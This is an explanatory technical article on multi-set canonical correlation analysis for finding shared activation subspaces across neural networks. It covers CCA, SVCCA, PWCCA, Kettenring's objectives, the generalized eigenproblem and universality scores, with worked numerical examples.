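# Finding shared subspaces across neural networks with multi-set canonical correlation analysis

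## What does it mean for neural networks to share a direction?

Multi-set canonical correlation analysis (MCCA), also called generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA), is a statistical method for finding patterns common to three or more tables of measurements on the same items. For neural networks, each table holds one network's internal activity, the items are the inputs that all the networks process, and the aim is to find how much of that activity the networks share. MCCA extends canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a method for two tables that Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes his examples, which were schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores, and the prices and quantities of related commodities. Most of the ideas behind MCCA already appear in CCA.

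### Activations and matched inputs

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. A layer with d neurons therefore represents an input as a list of d numbers. Stacking these lists for n inputs gives an activation matrix with n rows and d columns. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all n inputs. In a language model, a row usually represents one token (a word or a piece of a word) in its context.

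This comparison requires running both networks on the same inputs in the same order, so that row i corresponds to the same input in both tables. The columns don't need to match, and the networks can have different numbers of them.

Training does not tie neuron 17 of one network to neuron 17 of another, which makes it hard to pair neurons one to one. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights that read from them, leaves the network's output unchanged. Many neurons are also polysemantic, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains as responding strongly to several concepts with no apparent relation to each other. A concept may therefore be represented by one neuron in one network and spread over forty in another.

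Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how often a neuron in one model has a one-to-one match in another. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models with the same architecture but different random seeds, and searched the other four models for the neuron that correlated best with each neuron in the first. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly rotating the other model's neurons, a baseline for matches that don't depend on individual neurons. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.16 per cent in the small model. They acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is a convention, but no reasonable cut-off would show that neurons generally match one-to-one.

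The remaining neurons may still carry the same information in different combinations. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on vision models, in which separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. This is the reason for comparing directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's dimensions. If X is the activation matrix and w is a list of d weights, then Xw is a column of n values, one per input. A single neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Two networks share a direction when some w₁ in one and some w₂ in the other give columns that rise and fall together across the inputs.

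### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn the same things, and it has strong and weak forms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the strong form as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) tested the hypothesis on small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. All of them used a variant of one algorithm, but different networks learned different sets of representations, or learned the same ones in a different order. These results are evidence for a weak form of the hypothesis and against the strong one, at least on this task.

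For activation matrices, the weak form of sharing means that every network has a direction from which the same information can be read linearly. The strong form means that the same features also account for most of the variation in every network's activations. The weak form can hold without the strong one. Karakasis and Saad describe a parallel in wireless communication, where two base stations both receive the signal of a phone at the boundary between their cells, but at each station that signal is much weaker than those of nearby phones.

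There is a fair amount of evidence for some kind of similarity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists studies that found similar representations across random initialisations, widths, architectures and training objectives, and even between vision and language models. But these studies measured similarity in different ways, and a measure that ignores how strongly a feature is present can't support the strong form on its own.

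### Principal components and whitening

Researchers usually describe the main variation in a single network's activations by its principal components. The first is the direction of unit length along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2025) describes principal component analysis as a search for a signal in one large noisy matrix and CCA as a search for a signal common to two.

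CCA whitens the activations before comparing them, which removes the differences in variance. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction has variance 1 and different coordinates are uncorrelated. It turns a long ellipsoid of points into a round cloud. One way to whiten activations is to rotate them onto their principal components and divide each component by its standard deviation. If every column of X has mean zero, the covariance matrix is Σ = XᵀX/n, and XΣ^(−1/2) gives whitened activations. Σ must be invertible, so no neuron can be an exact linear combination of the others.

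### Canonical correlation for two networks

Let X₁ and X₂ be the centred activation matrices of two networks on matched inputs, Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ their covariance matrices, and Σ₁₂ = X₁ᵀX₂/n the cross-covariance between them. CCA looks for the pair of directions with the highest correlation:

maximise w₁ᵀΣ₁₂w₂, subject to w₁ᵀΣ₁₁w₁ = 1 and w₂ᵀΣ₂₂w₂ = 1.

The constraints fix the variance of both columns, X₁w₁ and X₂w₂, at 1, so the quantity to maximise is their correlation. The columns that maximise it are the first canonical variates, and their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The search then repeats, with the added constraint that each new variate must be uncorrelated with all earlier ones from the same network. This gives as many pairs as the smaller layer has dimensions, with correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … between 0 and 1.

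No step-by-step search is necessary in practice. Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, credit M. J. R. Healy's work of 1957 with a solution that finds all pairs at once. Substituting w₁ = Σ₁₁^(−1/2)u and w₂ = Σ₂₂^(−1/2)v turns the constraints into the plain requirement that u and v have length 1. What remains is to maximise uᵀKv, where

K = Σ₁₁^(−1/2) Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂^(−1/2)

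is the cross-covariance of the whitened activations. The largest value of uᵀKv over unit vectors is, by definition, the largest singular value of K. The singular values of K are therefore the canonical correlations, and its singular vectors give the directions.

Uurtio and colleagues illustrate the calculation on 60 simulated observations. One table has four random variables. The other has three, each made by adding noise to a copy of one of the four, and one of these copies has its sign reversed. The canonical correlations are 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92, with less noisy copies giving higher correlations. The reversed sign doesn't affect the correlations because a negative weight undoes it.

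Canonical correlations also have a geometric meaning, which the mathematician Camille Jordan worked out in 1875. All columns of the form X₁w₁ together make up the column space of X₁, a flat subspace of the n-dimensional space that has one axis per input. The column space of X₂ lies in the same n-dimensional space because the inputs match. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that any two subspaces have bases of perpendicular unit vectors in which each basis vector of the smaller subspace has its own partner in the other basis and is perpendicular to all the other vectors there. The angles between partners are the principal angles, and their cosines are the canonical correlations. For example, two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always meet in a line, so their first principal angle is 0, with cosine 1, and their second is the angle between the planes. A correlation of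 1 thus means that a direction lies in both column spaces, and a correlation of 0 means that the paired vectors are perpendicular.

### A rotated and stretched copy

A small example shows what CCA ignores. Network A has two neurons, a₁ and a₂. Network B is a copy of A after a rotation by about 53 degrees and a fivefold stretch along one axis, so that b₁ = 5 × (0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂) and b₂ = −0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂. On four inputs, the activations are:

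| Input | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −7 | 0.2 |

No neuron of B matches a neuron of A, since the correlations between them are all 0.6 or 0.8 in size. Whitening leaves A unchanged because A is already white, and in B it only divides b₁ by 5 because b₁ and b₂ are uncorrelated. The matrix K then has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so it is a rotation matrix and both its singular values are exactly 1. Directions in B recover A's neurons exactly, with 0.12b₁ − 0.8b₂ equal to a₁ and 0.16b₁ + 0.6b₂ equal to a₂ on every input. Any other weighted sum of A's neurons therefore has an exact counterpart in B too.

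A score s built from the canonical correlations alone is invariant to invertible linear maps, meaning that s(X₁, X₂) = s(X₁P, X₂Q) for all invertible matrices P and Q. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the main argument for wanting this invariance. The next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. Replacing X with XP and W with P⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged, so the network's output stays the same. A score that changed under P would therefore reflect a difference that has no effect on the output.

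They nevertheless argue against full invariance. Gradient descent is sensitive to such maps, and networks from different random starts tend to have similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction seems to carry information. An invariant score is the same whether two networks agree only in their large components or only in their small ones. It also stops being informative once a layer has as many dimensions as there are inputs. In the example above, the two dimensions of A have equal variance, while the first neuron of B accounts for 25/26, or 96 per cent, of the total, yet the canonical correlations are still 1. A high canonical correlation is therefore evidence for the weak form of universality, but testing the strong form also requires measuring how much variance the shared directions explain in each network.

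### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Early uses of CCA in deep learning tried to account for some of that variance. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treated a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' columns, and pointed out that plain CCA does not show how many directions matter to a layer. Suppose a 50-dimensional layer is compared with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain its 50 dimensions. The remaining 150 dimensions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other, but the canonical correlations are the same in both comparisons.

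Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), has two steps. It first reduces each layer to the leading principal components that together explain 99 per cent of its variance, and then applies CCA to what is left. The score is the mean canonical correlation,

ρ̄ = (1/c) Σᵢ ρᵢ,

where c is the dimension of the smaller set. As a demonstration, Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different random starts on the same regression task. The most active neurons of the two looked unrelated, while the top SVCCA directions were almost identical up to sign.

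SVCCA is invariant to rotations, but, as Kornblith and colleagues and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) note, it is invariant to other invertible maps only if the cut keeps the same subspace. If the stretch in the example above were 200 instead of 5, b₁ alone would hold more than 99 per cent of B's variance, so SVCCA would discard b₂ and find one shared direction where plain CCA finds two.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to the plain mean, since it counts every canonical direction as equally important. If 10 of a layer's 100 directions have correlation 1 and the other 90 have correlation 0, the mean is 0.1, even if those 10 carry most of the activity. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which they went on to use for comparing groups of trained networks, replaces the mean with a weighted one:

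ρ_PW = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical variate of the first network, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the column for that network's j-th neuron, so αᵢ roughly measures how much of the original activity lies along hᵢ. If the 10 shared directions hold 80 per cent of the total weight, the score is 0.8. In a synthetic test with a known shared part, Morcos and colleagues found that the plain mean fell well below the true amount of sharing as they added noise dimensions, while the weighted mean stayed largely stable.

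The weights come from the first network only, so exchanging the two networks can change the score. The weights also remove part of the invariance to linear transformations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) applies PWCCA to 20,000 pairs of translated sentences on the ground that it is invariant to these transformations, whereas Kornblith and colleagues list it as not invariant. The formula supports Kornblith and colleagues. An invertible map of the first network leaves every ρᵢ unchanged but alters the columns zⱼ and therefore the weights, so the score is invariant only to invertible maps of the second network.

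### What pairwise scores leave open

All of these scores compare two networks at a time. With three networks A, B and C, one can average the scores of the three pairs, but the average doesn't show whether all three share anything.

Pairwise canonical correlations do not determine whether three networks all share a direction. Suppose networks A, B and C have two dimensions each, and all the different signals they carry are uncorrelated with one another. If every network carries a common signal s and has a private signal as its other dimension, all three share a direction, and every pair has canonical correlations of 1 and 0. If instead A carries p and q, B carries q and r, and C carries r and p, each pair still shares one signal and has canonical correlations of 1 and 0, but no direction is common to all three. Any average of the pairwise scores, weighted or not, is therefore the same in both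 cases.

The second trio differs in that A matches B along one direction, q, and C along another, p. Running CCA on each pair separately does not constrain these directions to be the same. With M networks, it gives each network M − 1 sets of directions, one for each partner.

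## How does canonical correlation extend to three or more networks?

For each component, MCCA jointly fits M directions, w₁ to w_M, one per network, so that the canonical variates X₁w₁, …, X_Mw_M are as strongly correlated with one another as possible. With two networks there is only one correlation to maximize, but with M networks there are M(M − 1)/2 pairwise correlations, and the result depends on how one combines them.

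### Objectives for several tables

According to Parra's *Multiset Canonical Correlation Analysis simply explained* (2018), P. Horst proposed the first generalisations of CCA in 1961, and J. D. Carroll proposed another in 1968. J. R. Kettenring compared five objectives in a 1971 paper that became the standard reference. A 2015 thesis summarises at least 20 combinations of objective and constraint.

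Karakasis and Saad write all five of Kettenring's objectives in terms of Φ, the M × M matrix of correlations between the variates. If the variates are uncorrelated, Φ is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. Nonzero correlations move the eigenvalues away from 1, and each objective measures that movement differently. The last column shows each objective's value for two networks whose variates have correlation ρ ≥ 0.

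| Objective | Proposed by | Quantity | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMCOR | Horst | maximise the sum of the entries of Φ | 2 + 2ρ |
| MAXVAR | Horst, Carroll | maximise the largest eigenvalue of Φ | 1 + ρ |
| SSQCOR | Kettenring | maximise the sum of squared entries of Φ | 2 + 2ρ² |
| MINVAR | Kettenring | minimise the smallest eigenvalue of Φ | 1 − ρ |
| GENVAR | Steel | minimise the determinant of Φ | 1 − ρ² |

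Every value in the last column improves as ρ grows, so all five objectives reduce to ordinary CCA for two networks, but they differ for three or more. MINVAR and GENVAR are poor choices for finding what a whole group has in common, because a single pair of identical variates brings both to their minimum of zero, regardless of the other networks' variates.

Most applications use SUMCOR or MAXVAR. SUMCOR is the more obvious extension, because it maximises the sum of the pairwise correlations while every variate has variance 1. But *Scalable and Flexible Multiview MAX-VAR Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) and *Graph Multiview Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2018) both describe it as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. MAXVAR has a closed-form solution and is equivalent to finding one consensus column g, with a value for each input, that has the highest total squared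 correlation with the M variates.

SUMCOR and MAXVAR can rank solutions differently. Suppose again that network A carries the signals p and q, B carries q and r, and C carries r and p. If A and B both read out q, they correlate perfectly, C correlates with neither, and the pairwise correlations add up to 1. If each network instead reads out the sum of its two signals, every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the total is 1.5. SUMCOR therefore ranks the sums higher. MAXVAR ranks the two solutions equally, because the largest eigenvalue of Φ is 2 in both.

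### The generalized eigenproblem

The closed-form solution follows from a ratio of covariances. Let w be the M directions stacked into one long list. Let R be the covariance matrix of all the networks' activations joined side by side, with blocks Σ_kl = X_kᵀX_l/n, and let D be the same matrix with every block between different networks set to zero. Parra defines the inter-set correlation as the covariance between networks divided by the variance within them:

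ρ = (1/(M − 1)) × (Σ_{k≠l} w_kᵀΣ_kl w_l) / (Σ_k w_kᵀΣ_kk w_k).

The denominator equals wᵀDw, and the numerator equals wᵀRw − wᵀDw. Writing λ for the ratio wᵀRw / wᵀDw therefore gives λ = 1 + (M − 1)ρ. Since λ increases with ρ, the same w maximises both. At the maximum the derivative of the ratio with respect to w is zero, and this condition is the generalized eigenproblem

R w = λ D w, with ρ = (λ − 1)/(M − 1).

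The largest eigenvalue belongs to the component with the highest inter-set correlation. If the variates are identical in all M networks, λ = M and ρ = 1, and if they are uncorrelated, λ = 1 and ρ = 0. The smallest possible eigenvalue is 0, which occurs when the variates sum to zero, so ρ can't fall below −1/(M − 1). For two networks, the formula becomes ρ = λ − 1. Parra's note also uses this two-network formula once in the general derivation, but this is an error, because the note's other formulas and its code divide by M − 1.

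We can show that this is MAXVAR by writing each direction as w_k = c_k v_k, where v_k gives a variate of variance 1 and c_k is a scale. The ratio then equals cᵀΦc / cᵀc, and its maximum over c is the largest eigenvalue of Φ. The eigenproblem fixes the total variance of the M variates but not how it divides among the networks, and a network that contributes little to a component gets a small c_k. SUMCOR forces all the scales to be equal, and this constraint makes it hard to solve.

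The inter-set correlation is the plain average of the pairwise correlations only if every scale c_k is the same. Otherwise it is a weighted combination that gives more weight to networks with larger scales.

The other eigenvectors supply further components. MAXVAR guarantees only that the variates of different components are uncorrelated on average over the networks, as Geirnaert, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stimulus-Informed Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis for Group Analysis of Neural Responses*, which applies the method to brain recordings of several people. Parra states that they are uncorrelated within each network, but the eigenproblem only makes the covariances between two components sum to zero over the networks. In the trio with signals p, q and r, for example, the consensus columns p + q + r and p − q belong to two valid components whose variates are uncorrelated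 in A but have a correlation of −0.71 in B and 0.71 in C.

### Whitening followed by principal components

The eigenproblem has an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Substituting w_k = Σ_kk^(−1/2)u_k, as in the two-network case, turns it into an ordinary eigenproblem:

C u = λ u, with C = D^(−1/2) R D^(−1/2).

C is the covariance matrix of the table made by whitening each network's activations separately and joining them side by side. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of that table, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along the corresponding component. MCCA is therefore two rounds of principal component analysis, first within each network to whiten its activations and then across all the networks together.

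Tripathi, Klami and Kaski (2008), in *Simple integrative preprocessing preserves what is shared in data sources*, explain that this works because whitening leaves no structure within any single table, so variance above 1 in the joined table must come from agreement between at least two tables. For two tables, they show that the eigenvalues come in pairs, 1 + ρᵢ and 1 − ρᵢ, where the ρᵢ are the ordinary canonical correlations, and that any remaining eigenvalues are 1. The eigenvalues below 1 belong to the same variates with the sign reversed in one table.

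### The sum of projection matrices

The third form works with columns of n values instead of weights on neurons. For each network, define the projection matrix

P_k = X_k(X_kᵀX_k)⁻¹X_kᵀ.

Multiplying a column g by P_k gives the closest column to g that any weighted sum of network k's neurons can produce, which is the fitted value in a linear regression of g on the activations. If g has mean zero and length 1, the squared length of P_kg is the R² of that regression, the fraction of g's variance that network k predicts. MAXVAR looks for the g with the largest total,

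maximise gᵀ(P₁ + … + P_M)g, subject to gᵀg = 1,

and the solutions are the leading eigenvectors of the summed projections.

The eigenvalues are the same λ as before. Let Z be the joined table of whitened activations. Then ZᵀZ/n is C and ZZᵀ/n is the sum of the projections, and these two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. An MCCA eigenvalue is therefore the sum of M values of R², one for each network's prediction of the consensus column. A variable that five networks can reproduce exactly and that is unrelated to the rest has λ = 5.

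This form also distinguishes the two trios that pairwise CCA could not. In the trio where all three networks share s, s lies in three column spaces and has λ = 3, while each private signal has λ = 1. In the trio with p, q and r, each signal lies in two column spaces, so all three nonzero eigenvalues are 2.

The columns with λ = M span the intersection of all M column spaces, which contains everything that every network can reproduce exactly. Karakasis and Saad report a theorem by Sørensen and colleagues on when this intersection contains only the truly common signals. Suppose there is no noise, the common part has c dimensions and network k has L_k private ones. The theorem's conditions can hold only if c + (L₁ + … + L_M)/(M − 1) ≤ n, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, 10 common dimensions and 800 private ones in each network, the left side is 1,010 for five networks and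 970 for six, so the conditions can hold with six networks but not with five. Adding networks helps because a private direction can be mistaken for a common one only if all the other networks happen to reproduce it.

### One method under several names

The literature does not use these names consistently. Parra writes that the generalized eigenproblem is generally called SUMCORR because it maximises summed covariance under a constraint on the pooled variance. Karakasis and Saad use MAXVAR for the same solution and reserve SUMCOR for the problem in which each variate has variance 1. The M in MCCA can also stand for *multiway*, as in *Multiway canonical correlation analysis of brain data* (2019).

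The formula in a paper is a better guide to its method than the name. In *Multimodal Representation Learning Using Deep Multiset Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Somandepalli, Kumar and colleagues (2019) treat GCCA and MCCA as different methods and write that only MCCA considers covariance between the tables. But their GCCA is MAXVAR, which also depends on those covariances because they make up the off-diagonal blocks of R. Their MCCA also maximises the inter-set correlation but applies the same weights to every table, a restricted variant also called correlated component analysis.

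### The algorithm

In practice, the two-stage version is convenient because each stage allows a safeguard against unstable directions.

1. Record one activation matrix per network on n matched inputs.
2. Subtract each column's mean. Otherwise the average activation, which is constant across inputs, could pass for a shared component.
3. Compute each network's principal components and keep the leading ones, as in SVCCA.
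4. Whiten each network by dividing every retained component by its standard deviation. For ridge regularisation, divide by √(variance + μ) instead, where μ is a small positive constant.
5. Join the M whitened tables side by side into one table Z with n rows.
6. Compute the singular value decomposition of Z/√n. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues λ, the right singular vectors are the eigenvectors u, and the left singular vectors are the consensus columns g.
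7. Cut each u into M blocks, one per network. Undo the scaling and rotation of steps 3 and 4 on block u_k to obtain w_k, the weights on network k's original neurons.
8. Compute the variates X_kw_k, and rescale each to variance 1 if the analysis needs correlations between individual networks.

Without a ridge term, w_k is proportional to (X_kᵀX_k)⁻¹X_kᵀg, so regressing g on X_k gives the same directions as step 7, up to scale. The rescaling in step 8 makes little sense for a network whose block u_k is close to zero, because it would magnify a direction that contributes almost nothing to the component.

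Without truncation, step 4 would give a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the largest principal component. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons but its activations vary mainly along 50 directions. Whitening would scale the other 950, which may be mostly noise, to the same variance as those 50. Karakasis and Saad report experiments by Sørensen and colleagues in which MAXVAR failed to recover a known common subspace from tables like this, while an algorithm with a preset rank for each table recovered it. The disadvantage of truncation, as with SVCCA, is that it also removes shared signals with little variance.

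Ridge regularisation is more gradual. Geirnaert and colleagues add it to the eigenproblem by replacing D with D + μI, where I is the identity matrix. A principal component with variance v then enters the joined table with variance v/(v + μ) instead of 1, so large components hardly change and small ones shrink towards zero. The eigenvalues also shrink, so (λ − 1)/(M − 1) no longer equals the inter-set correlation, which has to be computed from the variates. Rescaling one network's activations doesn't affect plain MCCA, but it changes the result when all networks share the same μ, so it is sensible to bring the networks to a similar overall scale first.

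The choice between the equivalent forms depends mostly on matrix size. For five networks with 1,000 dimensions each and 100,000 inputs, C has 25 million entries, while the sum of projections has 10 billion. According to Karakasis and Saad, the computation needed to work with the joined table grows only linearly with the number of inputs, if there are more inputs than total dimensions.

Geirnaert and colleagues point out that correlated component analysis has far fewer parameters to estimate because it uses a single set of weights. It suits brain recordings with the same electrode positions on every head. Neurons in separately trained networks don't correspond in this way, so each network needs its own weights.

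### Readout weights and activation patterns

The weights w_k are used to compute a component's value from network k's activations. They do not show which neurons carry the component, because a neuron's large weight may serve only to cancel an unwanted signal in another neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first carries s + c, where s is a shared signal with variance 1 and c is an unrelated private signal with variance 9. The second carries only c. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly, so the readout weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second neuron's activation is unrelated to s.

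The activation pattern of a component is the list of covariances between its variate and each neuron, which is Σ_kk w_k. In the example it is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first neuron changes with s. Using the pattern as weights would give a poor readout of s, since the first neuron alone has a correlation of only 0.32 with s. Weights and patterns are the same up to scale if the activations are already white.

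Bach and Jordan's statistical model of CCA, which Karakasis and Saad describe, has the same distinction. It treats the activations in each of two sets as a hidden common variable multiplied by a loading matrix, plus noise. The best estimate of each set's loadings is its covariance matrix times its canonical directions, up to a change of coordinates in the hidden variable. The loadings describe how the common variable appears in the activations, and the canonical directions how to estimate it from them.

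Patterns are also more stable than weights. If two neurons are near-duplicates, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the variate, so two fits may produce very different weights but nearly the same pattern.

### Joined activations without whitening

Computing principal components directly from the joined original activations differs from MCCA. PCA maximises wᵀRw for a w of fixed length, whereas MCCA maximises it for a fixed total variance within the networks. PCA can therefore rank a direction highly just because one network varies a lot along it.

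If three networks all carry a shared signal with variance 1, and network A also carries a private signal with variance 100, then in the joined activations the shared signal has variance 3 along its best direction and the private signal has 100. Ranking by variance therefore puts the private signal first. MCCA reverses the order, with λ = 3 for the shared signal and λ = 1 for the private one.

Giving every neuron a variance of 1 doesn't solve the problem. If 50 neurons in one network all carry the same private signal, that signal still has a variance of 50 in the joined table, while a signal carried by one neuron in each of three networks has a variance of 3. Only fully whitening each network removes the correlations between its neurons that cause this effect. Ridge regularisation gives a result between those of MCCA and PCA. When μ is very large, D + μI is almost a multiple of the identity,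 so the MCCA directions approach the principal components of the joined activations.

Tripathi and colleagues compared their MCCA-based method with ordinary principal components on three collections of gene-expression data, measuring the results on held-out data. Their method kept clearly less of the variation specific to a single table at every number of dimensions. Random projections kept even less, so low table-specific variation does not by itself show that a method has found what the tables share.

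### Different kinds of sharing with the same eigenvalue

An MCCA eigenvalue combines how many networks take part in a component with how strongly they agree. With M = 3, suppose networks A and B carry exactly the same variable and C has nothing related to it. The correlation matrix of the three variates is

Φ = [1, 1, 0; 1, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1],

where semicolons separate the rows, and its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. Now suppose that each network has a version of a variable and that every pair of versions has a correlation of 0.5. Then

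Φ = [1, 0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5, 1],

with eigenvalues 2, 0.5 and 0.5. In both cases the leading eigenvalue is 2 and the inter-set correlation is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. The smaller eigenvalues differ, but in a real analysis they appear among hundreds of others, with nothing to link them to a particular component.

The eigenvector does separate the two cases. If u has length 1, the squared length of its block u_k is network k's share of the component's variance, and the shares add up to 1. They are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the first case and 1/3 each in the second. A network's share times λ is the R² for predicting the consensus column from that network. A and B therefore predict the column perfectly in the first case, while each network predicts two thirds of the column's variance in the second.

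In a third arrangement, A and C carry unrelated variables, each with variance 1, and B carries only their sum. B has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and C, and the leading eigenvalue is again 2.

| Arrangement | Correlations AB, AC, BC | λ | Shares of A, B, C | R² of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B identical, C unrelated | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three moderately similar | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
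| B is the sum of A and C | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |

The last row shows a limit of the shares. All three are above zero, yet A and C have nothing in common.

### When the eigenvectors reveal who shares what

Hasija, Lameiro and colleagues (2019), in *Determining the Dimension and Structure of the Subspace*, prove the conditions under which the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of C identify the full structure of sharing. In their model, each data set is an invertible linear mixture of hidden signals that are uncorrelated within the set. Each signal has a number, and signals in different sets can correlate only if they have the same number. This assumption is restrictive only for three or more sets, since CCA always finds such a pairing for two. They adopt it because it makes the problem tractable.

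The theorem on eigenvalues adds two conditions. First, correlation must be transitive, so a signal that correlates between sets 1 and 2 and between sets 2 and 3 also correlates between sets 1 and 3. Second, if a signal correlates across k ≥ 4 sets, each of its correlations must exceed ((k − 1)/k)². The number of eigenvalues of C above 1 then equals the number of signals that at least two sets share.

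The threshold is strict, at 0.56 for four sets and 0.64 for five, and it approaches 1 as the number of sets grows. It is meant to ensure that each signal produces only one eigenvalue above 1. Suppose there are two networks from each of two families, with a correlation of 0.9 within each family and 0.1 between networks from different families. The eigenvalues are then 2.1, 1.7, 0.1 and 0.1, so counting those above 1 would give two signals where the model has one.

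The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hasija and colleagues note that if all the correlations for a signal are equal, any positive value is enough, because one eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)ρ and the rest are 1 − ρ. They also simulated five sets, fixing the correlations among four of them at 0.7 and varying the correlations with the fifth. The count stayed correct below the threshold when there was little noise. But in this design Φ has only one eigenvalue above 1 whatever the varied correlations are, so the simulations do not cover the kind of case where the count goes wrong.

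Their theorem on eigenvectors shows that, under the same conditions, if an eigenvalue above 1 occurs only once, a set belongs to the group that shares the signal exactly when its block of the corresponding eigenvector is not zero. This is because all the correlations within the group are positive, and the leading eigenvector of a matrix with only positive entries has no zero entries. The first two rows of the table satisfy these conditions, and the shares identify the right networks, but the third row violates transitivity.

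The requirement that an eigenvalue occur only once matters for the λ = 2 example. If the same three networks contain both a variable that only A and B carry and another with a correlation of 0.5 between all three, the eigenvalue 2 occurs twice. Any combination of the two eigenvectors is then also an eigenvector, and an equal mixture has shares of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, which match neither variable. In the trio with signals p, q and r, the eigenvalue 2 occurs three times, and the same data can be read either as perfect agreement between pairs of networks or as moderate agreement among all three. Hasija and colleagues show that ties are harmless only if the tied signals belong to the same group of sets, because every mixture then has its zeros in the same blocks.

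Exact ties between eigenvalues are unlikely in measured activations, but sampling noise has a similar effect, mixing eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close. Noise also keeps the estimated blocks from being exactly zero, so Hasija and colleagues decide which ones to treat as zero with a bootstrap test, which resamples the data.

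## How is the amount of sharing measured?

MCCA returns a list of eigenvalues and, for each one, a direction per network. A universality score summarizes how much the networks share as a single number, computed from this output or directly from the activations. Researchers use at least six kinds of score, and the same networks can score high on one and low on another.

### The number of shared components

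The simplest score is the number of eigenvalues above a threshold τ:

K(τ) = number of i with λᵢ > τ.

Dividing K by the layer width d turns the count into a proportion. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the plain count, which is the number of eigenvalues that exceed those from shuffled data. It applies the method to the layers of a single language model instead of to separate networks.

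Applying an invertible linear map to any network's activations leaves K unchanged, provided the analysis uses neither truncation nor a ridge term. K therefore does not depend on how much of a network's variance the shared components explain. It also counts a component just above the threshold the same as one with λ = M.

K/d can exceed 1. The whitened activations have variance 1 along each of their Md dimensions, so the eigenvalues add up to Md. K/d can therefore come close to M/τ. In the trio with signals p, q and r, for example, each network has two dimensions but there are three components with λ = 2, so any threshold between 1 and 2 gives K/d = 1.5.

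### Shared by all or shared by some

Hasija and colleagues point out that the number of shared components has several valid definitions when there are more than two networks, because a component can be shared by only some of them. They give an example with three data sets of five signals each. One signal correlates across all three sets, three others each correlate across a different pair, and the fifth correlates with nothing. The number of shared signals is one if a signal must correlate across all three sets, two for any given pair of sets, and four if correlation across any two sets is enough.

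*SharedSAE* (2026) describes four language models with one common dictionary of 32,768 latents, which are learned features that are only active a few at a time. In total, 27,514 of the latents (84 per cent) are active in at least two models. The paper treats the latents that all four models use as a separate core.

For MCCA, these definitions correspond to different thresholds on λ. An eigenvalue is a sum of M values of R², each at most 1, so λ > M − 1 guarantees that every network predicts the consensus column to some extent. More generally, at least q networks have an R² of t or more whenever

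λ ≥ (q − 1) + (M − q + 1)t.

For ten networks and t = 0.5, λ ≥ 9.5 guarantees that all ten have an R² of at least t, and λ ≥ 8.5 guarantees that at least eight do. These thresholds can reject components that all the networks share. If all ten networks have an R² of 0.8, then λ = 8, and the component fails both tests. It is better to compute each network's R² for each component and count the networks that reach t. A later section covers how high a value must be to rule out chance.

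### The average correlation

The mean inter-set correlation measures the strength of agreement instead of counting components. Averaging Parra's inter-set correlation over the K leading components gives

ρ̄ = (1/K) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)/(M − 1),

which lies between 0 and 1. The value depends heavily on K. Because the eigenvalues have a mean of 1, the average over all Md components is exactly 0 for any set of networks. For two networks of equal width, K = d gives the mean canonical correlation.

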